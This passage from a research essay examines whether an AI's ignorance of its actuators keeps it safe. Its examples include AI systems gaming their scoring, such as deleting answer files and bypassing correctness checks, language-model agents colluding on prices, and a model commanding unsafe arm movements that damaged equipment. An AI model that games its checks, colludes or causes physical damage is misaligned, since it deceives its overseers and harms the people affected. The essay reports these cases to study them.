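Several developers have tried to remove that last requirement. *LAP* (Zha, 2026) describes a model, LAP-3B, that learns to express movements in ordinary language before it produces motor commands. It succeeded in more than half of its attempts on robots that were new to it, about twice the rate of the best earlier VLAs. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) hide the robot's hand from its wrist camera so that the policy can't learn to depend on what the hand looks like. After training with a single type of gripper, their model could operate a five-fingered hand.

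*OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far more bodies. It generated a million simulated arms with different joints, lengths and weights, and trained one policy on recordings from about 800,000 of them. The policy also receives a description of the arm it is controlling, which gives each joint's position, its axis of movement and the joints it connects to. The system can use a new actuator without practice because someone has described it, just as someone writes the entry for a software tool.

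OmniAct succeeded in 63% of attempts with simulated arms it had not been trained on. It would have succeeded in 36% if trained on only an eighth as many arms. A version of π0.5 trained on the Franka, a common research arm, succeeded in 18%.

π0.5's results on individual tasks suggest that, on unfamiliar arms, it could still choose the right action but lacked the knowledge to carry it out precisely. On its own arm, in similar simulated scenes, it closed things such as drawers in 73% of attempts and picked up objects in 30%. On the unfamiliar arms, it closed things in 69% of attempts but picked up objects in only 2%. Closing a drawer takes little more than a push in roughly the right direction, while picking something up requires placing the fingers exactly.

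Fan and colleagues also tested two real arms, a Franka and an OpenYAM, on picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The OpenYAM is a small arm unlike most of the simulated ones. The table shows successes out of 20 and whether the model had trained on that type of arm.

| Model | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 (new arm) | 13 (new arm) |
| Same simulated training, no description of the arm | 11 (new arm) | 0 (new arm) |
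| MolmoAct2, a VLA with a separate version for each arm | 14 (trained on it) | 7 (trained on it) |
| π0.5 | 13 (trained on it) | Failed or moved unsafely every time (new arm) |
| LAP-3B | 8 (trained on it) | 0 (new arm) |

Removing the description lowered OmniAct's score in simulation by only 5 percentage points. The description may matter much more for an unusual arm like the OpenYAM, although the second model in the table also differed from OmniAct in other ways. LAP-3B scored zero, which shows how much a claim about "unseen robots" depends on which robots the testers choose.

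Other systems need a little data from the new robot. DreamZero, a model released in February 2026, could perform unfamiliar tasks on a new robot after training on 30 minutes of data from it. Without that data, a version trained on the Franka succeeded in only 10% of attempts with Fan and colleagues' simulated arms. DreamZero's makers later founded Dream Labs. The company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, which controls many two-armed robots with no data from them, including a research robot from 18 years earlier. The company demonstrates this with selected recordings, which can show that Dream-1 sometimes works but not how often.

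Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one of Google DeepMind's new models adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence sells access to models that customers can adapt to their own machines by uploading data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A model can control a new body without any data from it, but a company that needs a robot to work reliably still usually collects some.

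### Learning a body by moving it

A robot can also collect the data itself. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that didn't know how its parts fitted together. It learned by repeating three steps:

1. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It simulated many possible bodies and kept the ones that would have tilted in the same way.
3. It chose the next movement by finding one on which the remaining candidates disagreed.

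After 16 movements, the robot had a model of itself good enough to plan how to move forward. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and developed a new gait.

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a table of about 13,000 gaits, each with a speed predicted by simulating the undamaged robot. When the robot was damaged, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. If that gait worked poorly, it lowered the predictions for similar gaits and tried another. It usually found a working gait within about ten trials and in less than two minutes, without having to identify which leg was broken.

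The two robots needed a similar number of real trials. Bongard's robot built a world model of its own body from them, which it could then use to plan. Cully's robot started with a detailed table of prior knowledge about an intact body, and it used its trials only to learn which gaits still worked. Preparing that table took tens of millions of simulated attempts. Both robots relied on a physics simulator that people had supplied.

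LocoFormer, a neural network that Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal introduced in 2025, is prepared for new bodies during training. It is trained by reinforcement learning on a huge variety of simulated robots, and it can control unfamiliar legged and wheeled robots without precise knowledge of how they are built. Its weights stay frozen while it adapts, as in other in-context reinforcement learning. Its memory is long enough to include earlier falls, so it can change how it walks after the first few. It can also cope with added weight or a failed motor.

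So a robot that is free to move can learn how its own body works within minutes. These three systems had little information about anything else. They learned which movements carry a body forward, which is very different from learning how moving an arm affects a lamp.

### Language models at the controls

General language models start from the opposite position, with broad task knowledge and almost no practice at moving. In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight employees who weren't robotics experts to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to the language model Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, couldn't do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

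In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks less than a year later with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged less than 10 minutes. It still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball but then knocked the ball about with poor control. The dog came with its own walking software, so this was largely a test of programming.

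In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models without such ready-made skills. When the models had to control a simulated humanoid's joints, none got it to stand up from the floor. When they directed a simulated arm's hand through kitchen tasks, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of them. Pairing the models with a vision-language-action model (VLA) greatly improved their results, although the VLA did better on its own. On three tasks that the VLA could never complete alone, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

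Missing motor knowledge explains only part of this failure. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move around the camera image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%, so it had often failed because it didn't know where things were. Speed is another obstacle, because a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models took several seconds to produce one. The models still mostly failed when the researchers removed this problem by pausing the simulation between commands.

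People can supply the motor knowledge separately. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a real humanoid robot with ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system tidied a kitchen it had never seen, with no extra training. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself understates what it can do as part of a robot system.

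GPT-6 Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling arms directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 42 simulated tasks without giving it any robot training. The model specified where the hands should go, and conventional software worked out the joint movements. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same software.

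| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Stack blocks as an instruction describes | 40% | 3% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |

Astra beats specialised policies when the hard part of a task is working out what to do, but loses to them when the hard part is making the right movement. In one attempt at a task based on mahjong, it picked the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts, while the best specialised policy succeeded 90% of the time. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

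Researchers disagree about whether a demonstration helps. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra performed substantially better with demonstrations in its input. Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's overall success rate. They did see Astra observe the results of its movements and correct them during an attempt.

### How quickly clumsiness is disappearing

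*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) tested nine language models on a real two-armed robot. Each model had 40 actions to complete a task such as stacking bowls or putting the cap on a pen, and received partial credit for completing some steps. The best models scored between 45% and 48%. From July to October 2026, the record score doubled about every 54 days.

That rate can't continue for long, because a score of 48% can double only once more before it reaches the maximum. The trend is also based on only a handful of models over four months. But speed and cost improved too. By the end of the period, the fastest model completed steps 4.4 times as quickly, and the lowest cost per step had fallen to less than a sixth of its starting level.

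Much of the remaining weakness is slowness. Leet and colleagues found that the models could usually identify the next step and a way to recover from a failed action, and that allowing more actions would almost certainly have raised their scores. In another study they describe, Astra could also write its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups on real robot arms, but attempts could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some movements remain very hard. In 180 attempts to stand two bottles upright, the models stood one up six times and never stood up both.

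Lack of robot training no longer reliably stops the best language models from doing slow jobs with a stationary arm. Anyone who gives such a model an arm and software to convert its targets into joint angles should assume that it can pick up and move objects. Without a trained controller, missing motor knowledge still seriously limits fast, precise or legged movement.

The remaining clumsiness isn't much of a safeguard either. In Leet and colleagues' tests, one model squeezed a pen lid so badly that it shot out of reach. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their trials on real arms after 33 attempts because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the equipment.

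## Deciding whether to try an action of unknown effect

Most of these robot controllers had some information about their new arms, from training or from a description. Suppose instead that the Go program's owner switches to a planner that can learn, and gives it a button that its world model doesn't cover. The planner could explore by pressing the button to find out what it does, or it could carry on as before. Its model makes no prediction for this action, so the decision depends on what the planner assumes about actions whose effects it can't predict.

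Suppose the planner's old action earns 0.5 points per step. Pressing the button earns either 1 point every time or nothing every time, and a single trial shows which. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, using the old action forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points.

### Optimism and pessimism

An optimistic planner fills the gap in its model with the best possible outcome. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, present a well-known algorithm of this kind, R-MAX, which works as follows:

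1. It starts with a model in which every action earns the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where the maximum reward continues for ever.
2. It computes the best plan for that model and follows it.
3. It records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the imaginary result with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

In the example, R-MAX initially values the button at 100 points, so it presses it immediately. If the first press earns nothing, R-MAX records the zero, but its model still predicts that the imaginary state will come next, so it presses again. R-MAX uses its recorded data in place of that prediction only after enough tries. With two states, a planning horizon of ten steps and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula requires more than 500 million tries, because the proof has to cover the worst case.

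In return, R-MAX is guaranteed that whenever it follows its plan, it either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning something new. But Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They describe a starting state in which only one action is good and any other leads somewhere much worse. No learner without prior knowledge can be expected to guess the right action.

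A pessimistic planner avoids actions of unknown effect. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) describes one for systems that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It treats an action as unknown unless it can guarantee that the model's prediction is accurate to within a set margin. Every unknown action leads to an imaginary state called HALT, which carries a large penalty at every step and has no exit. This planner never presses the button, and since it collects no new recordings, it never learns whether it should have. Pessimism can also serve as a safety method, but it is an assumption, as optimism is, so R-MAX and MOReL could make opposite choices with the same data and goal.

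### The value of finding out

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. If it gives the button a probability p of working, then pressing it once and acting on the result is worth

p · 1/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · γ · 0.5/(1 − γ)

The first term covers a button that works, and the second covers a wasted step followed by a return to the old action. The total exceeds the value of never trying, 0.5/(1 − γ), when

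p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

The threshold is about 9% at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999, so far-sighted agents try more actions of unknown effect.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, the agent expects to lose 0.45 points on the first press, since it gives up 0.5 for a 5% chance of 1. If the button works, the agent gains an extra 0.5 at every later step, a discounted total of 49.5 points. Five per cent of that is about 2.5 points. This is the value of information, the expected gain from being able to use the result in later choices. It is more than five times the expected loss, so the agent presses the button even though it is 95% sure that the button does nothing useful.

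Now add a probability q that a single press leads to a trap, where the agent earns 0 for ever whatever it does. A trial is then worthwhile only if

p + (1 − p − q) · γ/2 > 1/2

If γ = 0.99 and the chance of a lasting gain is p = 0.05, the agent won't try the action when q, the chance of an equally large lasting loss, is above about 4%. As γ approaches 1, the condition for trying it becomes p > q, because a wasted step matters little to a very patient agent.

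This calculation counts a press as a trap only if it harms the agent's reward. If the press would injure someone without affecting the points, it adds nothing to q. An agent can therefore be cautious about its own reward and still press a button that is dangerous to everyone else.

### An agent that stops trying

An agent that has never pressed the button has no direct evidence about p or q, so its estimates of them come from its prior, the probabilities it starts with. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the prior makes a Bayesian agent explore early and later stop for good.

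The old action again pays 0.5. The new one pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of one half to the new action never paying, and divides the other half among the possible starting steps, with 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) for each i. That makes a 25% chance that the action pays from step 0. Cohen and colleagues set γ = 0.9 and scale values so that always taking the old action is worth 0.5. Trying the new action at step 0 is then worth at least

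0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. But suppose that it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial is now worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't help because the agent learns nothing about the new action in the meantime. If the action starts to pay at step 150, the agent will go on earning half of what it could.

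More patience only postpones this. With this prior, after a failed trial at step n, the chance that the action will ever yield a reward is 1/(n + 3). At γ = 0.9, that chance drops below the 9% threshold after a failure at step 9. At γ = 0.999, it drops below the corresponding threshold after a failure at about step 1,000.

Stopping exploration can be sensible. As a boy, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped off something high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment would have to test such possibilities.

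### A prior that rules out the test

Cohen's agent considers only hypotheses about when a single action starts to yield reward. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It assigns each one a prior probability and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a useful case for testing whether an agent with every hypothesis available can stay ignorant.

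Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can. Their construction, the "dogmatic prior", has three steps:

1. Choose any policy π that a program could carry out, such as playing Go in a certain way and never pressing the button.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves just as an ordinary version of AIXI would predict, as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν pays 0 for ever.
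3. Give ν a far higher prior probability than the ordinary predictions, in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, ν gets about 99%.

While AIXI follows π, ν and the ordinary predictions agree about everything it will observe, so no observation can lower the 99%. Pressing the button has about a 1% chance of yielding any reward. On a scale where receiving the maximum reward at every step is worth 1, pressing is therefore worth less than 0.01. AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If it expects less, it has little to lose and may try something else.

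The policy π can be a bad one. In a game of guessing whether the next digit is 0 or 1, AIXI would stick to π even if π got only one digit in three right, which is worse than the half it would get by tossing a coin.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior by accident. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The result also depends on environments that contain traps. If AIXI considered only a standard class of environments in which it could recover from every mistake, and its planning horizon kept growing, it would eventually learn to act optimally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the construction by giving every environment a punishing twin. Leike notes that extra exploration would overcome the bias but can lead an agent into a real trap.

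AIXI's usual definition contains a milder form of pessimism. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop making predictions, and the standard formula counts no reward after that. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that when rewards are never negative and can be 0, this amounts to assuming the worst about whatever those programs don't predict.

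Wyeth and Hutter also describe an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but each use of the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the agent's predictions before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, then under the standard formula always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the agent instead assumed that it would keep receiving 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment, after its predictions ended, the risky policy would be worth 4/3 and the agent would switch to it. They conclude that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

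### Beliefs that confirm themselves

AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily those of actions it never takes. Economists have studied the same problem in people. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them, but their beliefs about untried actions may be false. For example, a baker who thinks a higher price would drive away every customer never raises the price, and so never learns whether this is true.

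Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a related idea in 1993. In a "subjective equilibrium", each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this to AI agents that predict one another's behaviour.

The baker's belief is easier to overturn than AIXI's, because the baker might see a competitor raise prices and keep its customers. The environment ν punishes only AIXI's own departures from π, so AIXI could repeatedly watch other people press the button safely without changing its belief.

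### Planners misled by their own models

The planner with the button had no prediction of what the button would do, but a neural network returns a prediction for any action it can take as input, as the cart controller did for speeds it had never tried. A planner using such a network may choose an untested action because the network wrongly predicts a benefit. *RENEW* (2026) calls this "model exploitation".

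Comparing many options makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 untested actions, each really worth 0.4 per step, while its old action is worth 0.5. Its predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will typically be about 0.72, so the planner picks that action and gets 0.4. With only ten untested actions, the highest prediction would typically be about 0.55.

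*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in planners that use learned world models. In one task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner generates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates 300 more like them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the plan it had after each round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted results kept improving. In one case the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

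Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Keeping each action within the range of the training data does not reliably prevent these losses. It reduced them from 52% to 37% in the two-room task, but left them at 16% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. There the planner mostly combined familiar actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The model's predictions were almost useless for telling good plans from bad ones. A separate check worked much better. It used a small network trained to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%.

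*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planning can lead a model into situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where small errors build up from step to step. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that planning success drops sharply for most models after even mild changes to things like colour, shape or background. But *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a task where its planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

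Theory also suggests that looking far ahead is risky. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, on any sufficiently large set of policies, essentially every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, though the mistake may be tiny. If δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a simple bound on the size of the mistake is 100δ at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.001 and rewards of at most 1 per step, these bounds are 0.1 points out of a possible 10 and 10 points out of a possible 100, respectively. The bound is loose, so the actual mistake may be much smaller. But a higher γ, which makes an agent more willing to try an unknown action, can also increase the reward it loses through errors about familiar ones.

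Lacking data on an action doesn't stop a planner like this from trying it, because its search favours the actions whose value its model overestimates most. R-MAX also tries actions it has no data on, but it uses the results to correct its model. A planner with a wrong model that never updates can make the same mistake every time.

### How stable ignorance can be

Premise 3 of the argument that ignorance protects is that the system's model doesn't grow. This can hold even for a system that can learn, if its beliefs keep it from ever pressing the button. Ignorance alone doesn't produce those beliefs, since R-MAX is just as ignorant and presses at once. A developer has to choose them, and evidence can overturn them. Suppose that AIXI has the dogmatic prior and a technician overrides its choice once, making it press the button. If it then receives any reward above zero, its belief in ν falls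 from 99% to zero, because ν says that every reward after a press is zero. Its next decision about the button then depends on the ordinary predictions that ν had outweighed.

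## Discovering uses by trial and error

Many optimizers are much simpler than AIXI. They don't predict the results of untried actions, so AIXI's choice about the button doesn't arise for them. They vary their actions, partly at random, and keep the variations that score well. Such an optimizer can find a use for an actuator without a world model, even one its designers didn't know was possible.

The Go program with frozen weights can't discover uses for the arm by trial and error, because the results of its actions don't change it. It could if its owner let some process keep adjusting it after connecting the arm.

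### A circuit that became a radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Layzell wanted a rate of 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second) from ten transistors and no capacitors. He left the design to an evolutionary algorithm, running on a circuit board whose electronic switches could join the transistors in any combination:

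1. A computer set the switches as a string of bits specified, which took less than a thousandth of a second.
2. It waited five thousandths of a second for the measuring equipment to settle, then sampled the output 20 times over two thousandths of a second.
3. It gave the circuit a score.
4. After testing a whole population of strings, it bred the next generation mainly from the best scorers, by splicing pairs of strings together.

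The score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength (amplitude) of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 samples, and k a constant. The second part is largest for a steady signal at exactly 25 kHz. A circuit at 60 Hz or below received only a.

Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise, because early attempts that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate, so the algorithm had nothing to select. Partial credit makes this kind of search much faster. The robber at the banker's five-digit keypad may need 100,000 tries if he learns only whether the whole code is right, but he would need at most 50 if the keypad clicked after each correct digit.

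Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and unstable. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and those waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

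The experimenters chose the 60 Hz limit so that circuits couldn't score by picking up the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 Hz. The limit didn't stop circuits from picking up signals from the computers.

Neither the algorithm nor the circuits represented radio waves, so the first three premises of the argument that ignorance protects hold almost trivially. Nothing was deliberate, no model contained the effect and no model grew. The search still found the unintended use, and selection favoured it in every later generation. Only premise 4, that harm that isn't deliberate is rare or small, could protect against a harmful use found this way, but selection makes such a use common.

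### Why the laboratory mattered

Adrian Thompson had obtained a similar result with a reconfigurable chip. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, and he gave it no clock or other timing parts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the search found a perfect solution after 5,000 generations. When Thompson then disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the working circuit, the circuit performed worse. These parts probably influenced the rest through some electromagnetic effect that a human designer wouldn't have considered. The circuit also depended on quirks of that particular chip, and *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) reports that it worked only within 5°C of normal temperature.

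Both searches tested every candidate on real hardware. A simulation contains only the effects its programmer thought relevant, so a simulated circuit board would have had no nearby computers and no radio waves to pick up. Bird and Layzell describe a simulation of the successful oscillators that didn't oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit. Other circuits on the same board depended on the oscilloscope measuring them, or stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

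Bird and Layzell name three conditions for an optimizer to build itself a new sense by trial and error. The device must be in the physical world, and its parts must have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of disturbance. They knew of only one earlier example. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron solution, in which metal threads grew and dissolved, and gave the threads more current when they behaved usefully. After about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

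A robot arm meets the first condition, but the parts of an arm with six motors and a camera have much more fixed roles than loose transistors do. The radio is therefore weak evidence that a learning Go program would turn its arm into something exotic. It is better evidence that a list of an actuator's intended effects is incomplete and that a search can use the missing ones.

### Exploits in software

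Simulations leave out most physical effects but add errors of their own. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of searches that exploited such errors. In one, creatures evolved to swim in simulated water by twitching small parts of their bodies very fast. The simulator calculated motion with a simple step-by-step method, whose errors built up during quick movements and pushed the creatures along at impossible speeds. In another, a search for a gentle way to brake aircraft landing on a ship found forces so large that the number overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

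The most relevant of these cases to the Go program is a 1997 contest in which students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program was an evolved neural network that could name squares at almost any distance. It won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

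This network had even less knowledge of computers than AlphaGo has of human fear, but it won by playing a legal, distant move that crashed its opponent. That move worked in one step, whereas AlphaGo never spells out threats in stones partly because it would gain nothing from an unfinished threat. The other difference is that the network's opponents could crash, so the move's effect changed its score.

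Another search was supposed to repair a faulty program by making its output match the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. A frozen AlphaZero with a command line wouldn't tamper with a stored chess game, but a search with no concept of a file can do so by accident and be rewarded for it.

A search can sometimes find a way to use an actuator that has been disabled. Researchers removed a simulated arm's command to open its gripper, though the fingers could still be forced apart. They expected the arm to push a small box about clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to sweep the gripper into the box so that the impact forced the fingers open and they closed around it.

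Such searches now often use language models to propose candidates. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary selection to speed up code for graphics chips. After outsiders questioned some of the results, the company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the scoring code that let some candidates avoid the correctness check.

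### New uses for old actions

All these searches stopped at one trick. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which new tricks kept appearing. Hiders received 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents could move, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place so that the other team couldn't shift it. They were penalized for straying too far but received no other reward, not even for touching the boxes and ramps around them.

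The agents learned by reinforcement learning, playing against each other. At first they just ran and chased. Their use of the objects then developed as follows:

- After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together into shelters and locked them.
- After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in.
- After 10 million more, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
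- After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

The researchers call the ride "box surfing". It works because an agent in this simulation can move itself even when it is off the ground, and a box it is grabbing moves with it. The grab and move actions had been available from the first game. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, so if they had inspected the agents at that point, they would have been falsely confident about what the seekers could do with these actions.

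The agents needed more than 130 million games of practice, which the simulation ran in 34 hours. If each game took one minute in the real world, playing that many one after another would take about 250 years.

### Setting prices from scratch

Giving the same actuator to programs that know different amounts can show how much knowledge speeds up trial and error. A firm that lets a program set its prices gives it one simple way to act on the world. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave this ability to programs that knew nothing about markets.

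Two Q-learning programs each sold one product in a simulated market and chose among 15 prices in every period. Each program observed only the previous period's two prices and its own profit. Its table held a score for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices, or 3,375 scores in total. The table didn't identify either past price as a competitor's. The programs chose at random at first and relied increasingly on their scores over time.

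A unit cost 1 to produce. If each firm simply did its best against the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured how far profits rose between these two levels:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N is that profit at the competitive level, and π_M is that profit under monopoly. Δ ended up between 70% and 90% in all the learning settings tested. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

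High prices alone could mean the programs had learned badly. An earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found raised prices even among programs with no memory, which couldn't have punished a rival for undercutting them. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by lowering its own price about 13% from 1.78. Both usually returned to the old price within five to seven periods, and the program that had made the cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit. Over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or set them to maximize only immediate profit, most of the extra profit disappeared.

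The table of scores thus came to encode a threat and a response to threats, without representing a rival, a customer or a law. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks (2025)* finds that such programs can also learn, by trial and error alone, to adjust their prices to demand. The incentive to undercut is stronger when demand is high, and the programs' prices reflect this as economic theory predicts.

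### The same job with knowledge

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in almost the same market. They told each model to maximise long-run profit and gave it the unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, up to 100 periods of past results and its own notes. They didn't tell it how demand worked, that its competitor was a computer, or that it should avoid price wars.

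Each run lasted 300 periods, and by the last 50 periods the models' prices were well above the competitive level. The first experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026, the average price with GPT-5.2 was 1.79, and Δ works out to about 43%. GPT-4 charged less when its instructions mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents with no market history whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to more sales, and the agents said yes in all 40 tries. A Q-learning program has to discover this by losing customers. Before setting their prices, the GPT-4 agents also wrote about wanting to avoid price wars. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning of a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

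| | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of markets at the start | None | Broad, from pretraining |
| Periods | 850,000 on average at a middle setting | 300 |
| Time at one price a day | About 2,300 years | 300 days |
| Time at one price every five minutes | About 8 years | 25 hours |

The gap overstates the value of knowledge. Calvano and colleagues counted a program as finished only when its strategy had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, though prices started to rise much earlier. Q-learning is also slow because it updates one entry in its table at a time, and other methods learn faster from the same data. But the difference is almost 3,000 times, so it would still be large after correcting for both.

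Knowledge also matters when the program gets another actuator. Fish and colleagues let their models influence each other only through prices. Their paper cites an experiment that the company Andon Labs published in 2026, in which language models running simulated businesses colluded through other channels. A Q-learning program with an email account would first have to find, among trillions of strings of letters, one that a competitor could read.

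### Petrol stations and other doubts

Critics of the Q-learning results doubt that real firms would use such programs. Fish and colleagues write that training is long and costly and that competitors could exploit a program while it is still learning. They cite *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel among the works that raise these obstacles. The simulated markets were also very simple. When a third firm entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60% and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

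German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in about 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how they set prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and the increase took about a year to appear.

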